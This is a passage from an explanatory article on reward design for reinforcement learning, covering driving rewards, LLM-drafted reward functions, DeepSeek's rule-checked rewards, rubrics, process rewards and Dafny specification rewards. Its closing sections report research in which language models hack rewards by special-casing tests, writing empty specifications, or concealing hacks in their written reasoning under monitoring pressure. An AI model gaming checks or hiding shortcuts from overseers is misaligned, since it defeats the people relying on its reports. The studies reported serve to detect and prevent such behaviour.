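$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835$$

Driving therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than about 16.5% of its trips. That threshold is one crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 110 meters. This reward function passes the second check because it ranks success above parking and parking above a crash, but no one would accept a car that crashed this often.

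The time limit also affects whether driving has a higher return than staying parked. When other objects block the car's view, episodes last up to 60 seconds, so staying parked has a return of −3. If crossing still takes 4 seconds, driving is better even with a crash on 35% of trips. The longer limit therefore makes it optimal to take more risk when the blocked view calls for more caution. With the original 20-second limit, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000 to make parking better whenever the car crashes more than once in 10,000 trips.

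Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates allowed by nine driving rewards, including the one for a racing game, with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The estimates depend on assumptions about speed and distance, but reasonable changes to these wouldn't close the gap.

### Comparing rankings

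The second check can also produce a score. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for practitioners, which is Kendall's tau between a person's ranking of some trajectories and the ranking of those trajectories by return. All the trajectories start in the same state, so potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the potential is zero at the end of each trajectory.

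Most people would rank a successful drive above a parked car, and a parked car above a crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that the CARLA reward gives these outcomes returns of 1,003, 0 and 501. It therefore orders two of the three pairs as people would but places the crash above the parked car, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The intersection reward orders all three pairs correctly and scores 1. A reward can therefore score perfectly on outcomes that are certain and still encourage far too much or too little risk, so the designer still needs the indifference point.

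*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate EARS, a method that produces a reward function without running an agent. This is useful when trials are slow or dangerous. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also estimate a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode.

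Next, the method generates outcomes by drawing random totals from those ranges, and a person chooses the better of two. Each choice limits the possible weights. Suppose someone accepts 30 more days of lockdown to avoid 100 critical cases. The weight on a critical case must then be more than 0.3 times the weight on a day of lockdown. The method then looks for the pair whose ranking varies most across the remaining possible weights, and presents that pair next. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

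People compare totals for whole episodes in this format, so they should avoid the mistake of scoring single steps. The method doesn't use a learning algorithm, so it can't overfit to one, but it also can't reveal loopholes that an agent would find.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues used, with two true rewards per simulator. They compared it with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. Direct prompting often produced poorly aligned rewards, even when the prompt described the true reward in great detail. EARS did better in nearly every case, including when a language model made the comparisons from a written description. The main exception was one of the traffic rewards.

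No people took part in these tests. When the true reward supplied the answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to translate it into the features that EARS had chosen. They fitted that translation to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring, which may have favored EARS. The tests in which a language model answered aren't affected. They also acknowledge that people may find it hard to compare outcomes that could never happen.

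### Rewards drafted by language models

Eureka, introduced in 2023, automates the usual cycle of writing, testing and revising a reward function. A language model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains an agent on each one, scores the agents on the task and keeps the reward function whose agent scored highest. It then gives the language model a summary of how the value of each term in that function changed during training, and the model uses this to write the next batch.

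*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of reward design with Eureka for a robot arm learning to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions. The best led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best one and prompted the model to revise it based on how the values of its terms for reaching, pressing and centering had changed during training.

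Eureka's search is still trial and error, so its reward functions can overfit to the training algorithm it uses. Someone also still has to define success. If the score doesn't measure how the robot completes a task, the search won't take that into account.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that Eureka trained to deliver a package. The instructions were to stand behind the package, stay in contact with it and push it to the goal, but the robot threw it there instead. Eureka's numerical feedback didn't show the difference.

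Their own system, the Reward Design Agent, adds a model that can interpret video. It divides the instructions into subtasks, uses recordings of each trained agent to score every subtask from 0 to 1, and explains what went wrong. In one round, the robot leaned its upper body against the package instead of pushing with both hands. The system gave that subtask 0.5 and rewrote the reward function to reward forward motion only while both hands were touching the package.

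On four humanoid tasks, the new system scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but it completed the tasks less often (0.42 against 0.52). On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems scored similarly on both measures, and both completed more tasks than human-written reward functions did. In tests on two tasks, adding the video analysis to Eureka produced most of the improvement in following instructions.

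However, GPT-4.1 assigned the scores for following instructions, also from video. The Reward Design Agent uses a related model to choose between reward functions, so its choices may partly reflect what such models tend to score highly. The agent also had trouble when the reward for one subtask interfered with a later subtask. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, much as the reward for grasping kept the Lego arm from stacking its brick.

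### Which parts of the loop help

These systems are hard to compare using their original papers, because the papers use different language models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 of the systems in a common framework and compared six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidates, except with one method, which tries one candidate at a time.

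REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions and combines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The study then tested 30 design choices, one at a time, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that had the highest return under its own reward function at any point in training
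- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- using task success to score the candidates
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

Many plausible ideas had small or uncertain effects, including giving the language model advice on reward design or showing it the simulator's source code. In another experiment, the Reward Design Agent gained five design choices after a short search on four tasks. This version and a variant that could see the benchmark's own reward took the top two places overall, even with those four tasks excluded.

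Further revision brought diminishing returns. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The study measured how far each reward function was from the one supplied with the benchmark, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Revision didn't generally bring the reward functions closer to the benchmark's, and closer ones didn't produce better agents. This fits with Sowerby and colleagues' finding that agents can learn at different speeds from equally correct rewards.

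### High scores for strange movement

Two of the study's authors also rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had completed the task and how natural its behavior was. They didn't know which system had produced each clip. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

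The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand to test whether the reference reward was at fault. One made the robot hop while facing backward, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so an agent doesn't need to walk or crawl normally to score well. The language models weren't given this reference reward, but most of the systems used it to select which candidates to keep.

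Strange movement isn't necessarily a failure if the designer cares only about speed, but on these two tasks the raters also thought the robots had mostly failed to do what the description asked. The raters' average completion rating was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average benchmark score was 0.33. In another task, a robot arm scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

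Two raters are too few to represent people in general, and both knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Completion ratings based on video matched the benchmark closely on tabletop tasks (0.78) but only weakly on the assistive tasks (0.36), where success can depend on forces that a viewer can't see. A vision-language model's ratings showed the same weakness, and they were furthest from the benchmark on the highest-scoring policies. This is a problem for any system that uses video to choose between good reward functions.

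### Drafts that fail on sparse tasks

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single draft for grid tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. The drafts failed in two main ways. In reward flooding, the agent collects so much shaping reward that it can score well without finishing the task, for example if it earns a bonus on every step while holding the key. In the other, the language model's code interprets the simulator's data incorrectly, so the reward function doesn't respond to the events it is supposed to reward.

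One repair method trains an agent for 500 episodes, then checks its average return and success rate. If the return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the method flags flooding. If both are below 0.1, it flags shaping that may be too weak. The language model uses these warnings to revise its code, up to three times.

On the larger key-and-door grid, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% with repaired rewards. On a task with a corridor and a locked room, repair raised success from 31.2% with a single draft of the reward to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs. On a small grid with lava, agents did better without shaping, succeeding 64.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% with a single draft and 54.4% with a repaired one.

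Wang and colleagues' controls weaken the case for the repair loop. A large part of the gain came from giving the language model a list of common failures, whether or not the method had detected them. When the model wrote single drafts with the same list and full documentation, the benefit of repair varied across three language models and two tasks, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing four drafts and keeping the best worked about as well as repair. On the larger key-and-door grid, almost all the variation in success came from differences between drafts rather than between training runs, so it makes sense that trying several drafts would help.

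The checks also need a clear test of success. Simulated running tasks don't have one, so a robot that was learning well could trigger the flooding warning, and the language model would then revise a working reward function. Wang and colleagues used the trend in the robot's return instead. This removed one source of false warnings but didn't reliably improve the robots' running.

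## Hand-written rewards in the training of language models

Developers use hand-written rewards to train language models. The model is the agent, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds more text. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a short program can then check the answer.

### Checking answers by rule

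The Chinese company DeepSeek described such a system in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards, which added two terms with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The format term required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. The accuracy term depended on the kind of problem. In mathematics, the model wrote its final answer in a box and received 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. A program for a coding contest had to pass a set of tests.

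The accuracy term is a target-state reward because it depends only on the final result. DeepSeek chose this because it expected rules about how to reason would keep the model from finding better methods. The choice limits which problems developers can use, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It included multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a random guess earns the reward 12.5 to 25% of the time.

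DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem, 16 in this case, and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training favors or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If accuracy is the only reward and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Adding a constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean. If all 16 answers are wrong, the accuracy term provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16, so the reward is still sparse on hard problems.

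R1-Zero could learn from this reward because it started from a model that already solved some of the problems. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although the reward had no term for length. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that PPO, a common alternative to GRPO, usually subtracts a penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) for departing from an earlier version of the model. These penalties add up, so they can discourage long answers much as a step penalty does.

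The reward also left out readability, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

R1 also had to handle tasks such as writing, for which DeepSeek had no reliable scoring rule. For these tasks, DeepSeek used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with these models could lead to reward hacking.

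### Length limits, separate experts and checklists

Later systems kept rule-checked rewards but added other kinds. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the language model scored higher when DeepSeek removed a limit on answer length, which a reward model had enforced. With the limit, the language model matched a competitor, Kimi K2 Thinking, while using far fewer tokens. A length term therefore reduces both computation and accuracy, and its weight determines how much accuracy the developer gives up.

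R1's final stage trained one model on several kinds of task at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or work as an agent. Each expert has rewards that measure success in its domain. A single model then learns to imitate all the experts on answers that it generates itself. Developers can change one expert's reward without rebalancing the others.

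For open-ended tasks, developers now often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports this way, with criteria that software generates for each question. A judge model scores every criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is the weighted average after dividing each score by 4:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

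If one criterion has a weight of 3 and receives full points, and another has a weight of 1 and receives half points, the reward is 0.875. *DEEPRUBRIC* adds smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use.

A checklist can encourage padding. If it only rewards covering certain points, adding material can raise the score but never lower it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this on research questions. Training with rubric rewards raised the answers' coverage from 51.8 to 62.9, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. But at most 1% of those preferred answers passed a separate test for including only helpful material and avoiding repetition, compared with 35 to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

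DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the extra coverage justified the length when ranking whole answers, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of padding than of worse answers overall.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested the reward before any training. It edited the untrained model's answers, by merely naming an extra item or by adding unrequested material, and measured how the reward changed. A developer can use this kind of check to find an incentive to pad answers before training a model.

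### Rewarding the answer or each step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes outcome rewards, which depend on the final answer, from process rewards, which score each reasoning step. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't identify which step led to success or failure. Process rewards provide more guidance but are harder to collect and easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly.

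People can label each step of a solution as right or wrong, but this takes a lot of work. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a common automatic method, in which a model completes the solution many times from the same point. The share of completions that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success from that point. With 16 completions and a true chance of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so a small improvement is easy to miss.

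Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a process reward should measure the change in this chance. Let $s_h$ be the problem and all the reasoning before step h, and let $p_\mu(s)$ be the estimated chance that a model μ, called the prover, reaches the correct answer from s. The reward for step h is

$$r_h = p_\mu(s_{h+1}) - p_\mu(s_h)$$

This is a signed progress reward. If one step raises the chance of success from 30% to 50% and the next lowers it to 20%, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. Over a complete solution, the rewards add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance at the start, whatever the steps in between, so $p_\mu$ works as a potential function.

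Setlur and colleagues score each step by adding its own progress reward, multiplied by a weight, to an estimate of the final outcome. They leave out the progress rewards of later steps, so a good early step gets credit even if the solution later fails. This can help the model explore, but it also means the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

The usefulness of the progress reward depends on the prover. If the prover is the model in training, the progress reward adds no information, because the learning algorithm already estimates the same changes from the outcome reward. If the prover is so strong that it succeeds from any point, a useful step earns no more reward than a restatement of the question. The same happens if the prover is so weak that it fails from every point.

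Setlur and colleagues made stronger provers by letting a model try K times and counting the prover as successful if any attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the resulting reward for two steps that each double the model's chance of success.

| Model's chance before and after the step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
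|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.0008 |

More attempts make progress on the harder problem easier to detect, but with 32 attempts the reward almost disappears on the easier one.

Setlur and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over training on outcome rewards alone, while previous attempts with automatically labeled steps had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%. The models also learned about six times as efficiently. The smaller model was the best prover for both sizes.

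These were small models from 2024. DeepSeek later got much larger gains with outcome rewards, and decided against learned process rewards for reasoning because its models could hack them. The two results suggest that progress rewards can speed up learning but aren't necessary when a strong starting model can already solve some of the problems.

The form of the step reward also matters. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover and rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success after it, instead of for the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover is likely to succeed after any restatement, so every restatement earned a high reward. The corridor robot had a similar incentive to wait beside its charger when it earned a reward at every step for being close.

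### Passing tests without solving the problem

Passing a set of tests is a proxy for being a correct program. A program can pass by recognizing the test inputs and printing stored answers, or by exiting with a success signal before the tests run. It can also pass with an ordinary mistake that none of the tests reveals.

DeepSeek tried to reduce this last problem when it collected programming contest questions from two websites that don't publish their tests. It had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs, used correct human submissions to remove faulty tests, and then kept the tests that caught mistakes in incorrect submissions. These tests can still miss mistakes that the incorrect submissions didn't contain, and they don't stop a program from interfering with the testing software.

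Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on contest problems and found consistent reward hacking across a range of models and settings. The models had learned about possible hacks beforehand, from their instructions or from extra training documents, so the results don't show how often models would discover the hacks by themselves.

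The experiment repeated an earlier one by Anthropic. According to the forum post *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Anthropic found that models that learned to hack their rewards also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotage. Black and colleagues found this other misbehavior only in some tests and not reliably, so a model that exploits a faulty test doesn't necessarily become harmful elsewhere.

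Newer models may also hack less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Empty specifications

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that a program meets a specification, which lists what must be true of the program's inputs and outputs. When a language model writes the specification, however, it can make the proof trivial by writing one that any program meets, such as a specification that only requires "true" to be true.

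*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model receives a finished program and must write its specification, along with notes that help the verifier find a proof. A weak specification causes trouble later because Dafny checks other parts of the software against the specification, not the program itself.

The reward has four stages, and an answer that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones.

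| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains readable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

To prepare the last stage, a language model generates inputs, and the real program runs on them to produce the right outputs. The language model then generates plausible wrong outputs. Since the program always gives the same output for the same input, an accurate specification should reject all the wrong ones.

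One example program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only nonempty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. A stronger one also requires the result to be in the list, but still allows any result for an empty list.

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
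|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

If both specifications pass the verifier, the weak one earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 and the stronger one earns 0.875. A reward for verification alone would give them the same score.

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards that set the whole reward to zero. The first applies if the model changes the program or uses an "assume" statement, which tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof. The second applies if the specification is empty or requires "false" of the inputs, and so excludes every input. Without the second safeguard, an empty specification would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn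 only 0.20. The model could then settle on empty specifications early in training, even though the best policy is to write accurate ones.

The second safeguard only partly removes this incentive. A specification that only requires the largest-number program to return at least −1 isn't formally empty, but it accepts all four wrong outputs in the table. With the notes needed for a proof, it would still earn 0.50. The fourth stage makes such a specification a poor choice only once the model can write better ones that pass the verifier.

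Huang and colleagues compared their reward with a yes/no version of the fourth stage, which gives a reward if the new specification is provably at least as strong as an existing reference. Training with each reward started from the same model, which had already been trained on Dafny examples. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts per program on a benchmark not used in training.

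| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Yes/no comparison with a reference | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| Share of wrong outputs rejected | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The last column favors the new reward because it uses the same kind of test as that reward's training. But the new reward also produced more specifications at least as strong as the reference, 9.1% compared with 7.8%, even though the yes/no reward was used to train the model for exactly that.

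A yes/no reward can stop encouraging improvement too early, as happened with a program that searches a list for a name. The reference specification requires a match to exist whenever the program reports one, but allows the program to miss a match. It rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained on the yes/no reward added a requirement that the program report a match in the first position. The resulting specification earned the full reward because it was stronger than the reference, but it rejected only 5 of the 8. The model trained on the graded reward required the program to report a match exactly when one existed, which rejected all 8.

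Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage in a test on a smaller model. The specifications then rejected more wrong outputs than under the full reward (29.4% compared with 22.2%). The model had improved on this proxy but become worse at producing usable specifications, since fewer programs passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the program does what its author intended. The outputs counted as correct come from running the program, so if the program has a bug, an accurate specification describes the bug too.

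### Training on written reasoning

SpecRL's safeguards check the finished answer. Adding a penalty when a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning could hide the shortcut without stopping it. One of Google's training runs suggests that training pressure on the reasoning can have this effect.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how training affected a model's written reasoning. Google analyzed an existing small run that didn't contribute to Argon or any other production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

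The fall of 61% measures how often such terms appeared, not how many hacks the model used. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The training would then have made the reasoning look better while the model hacked more often.

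In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate. Black and colleagues found that a penalty for departing from the original model also led to hidden hacking, in which models exploited the tests while writing as if they were solving the problem.
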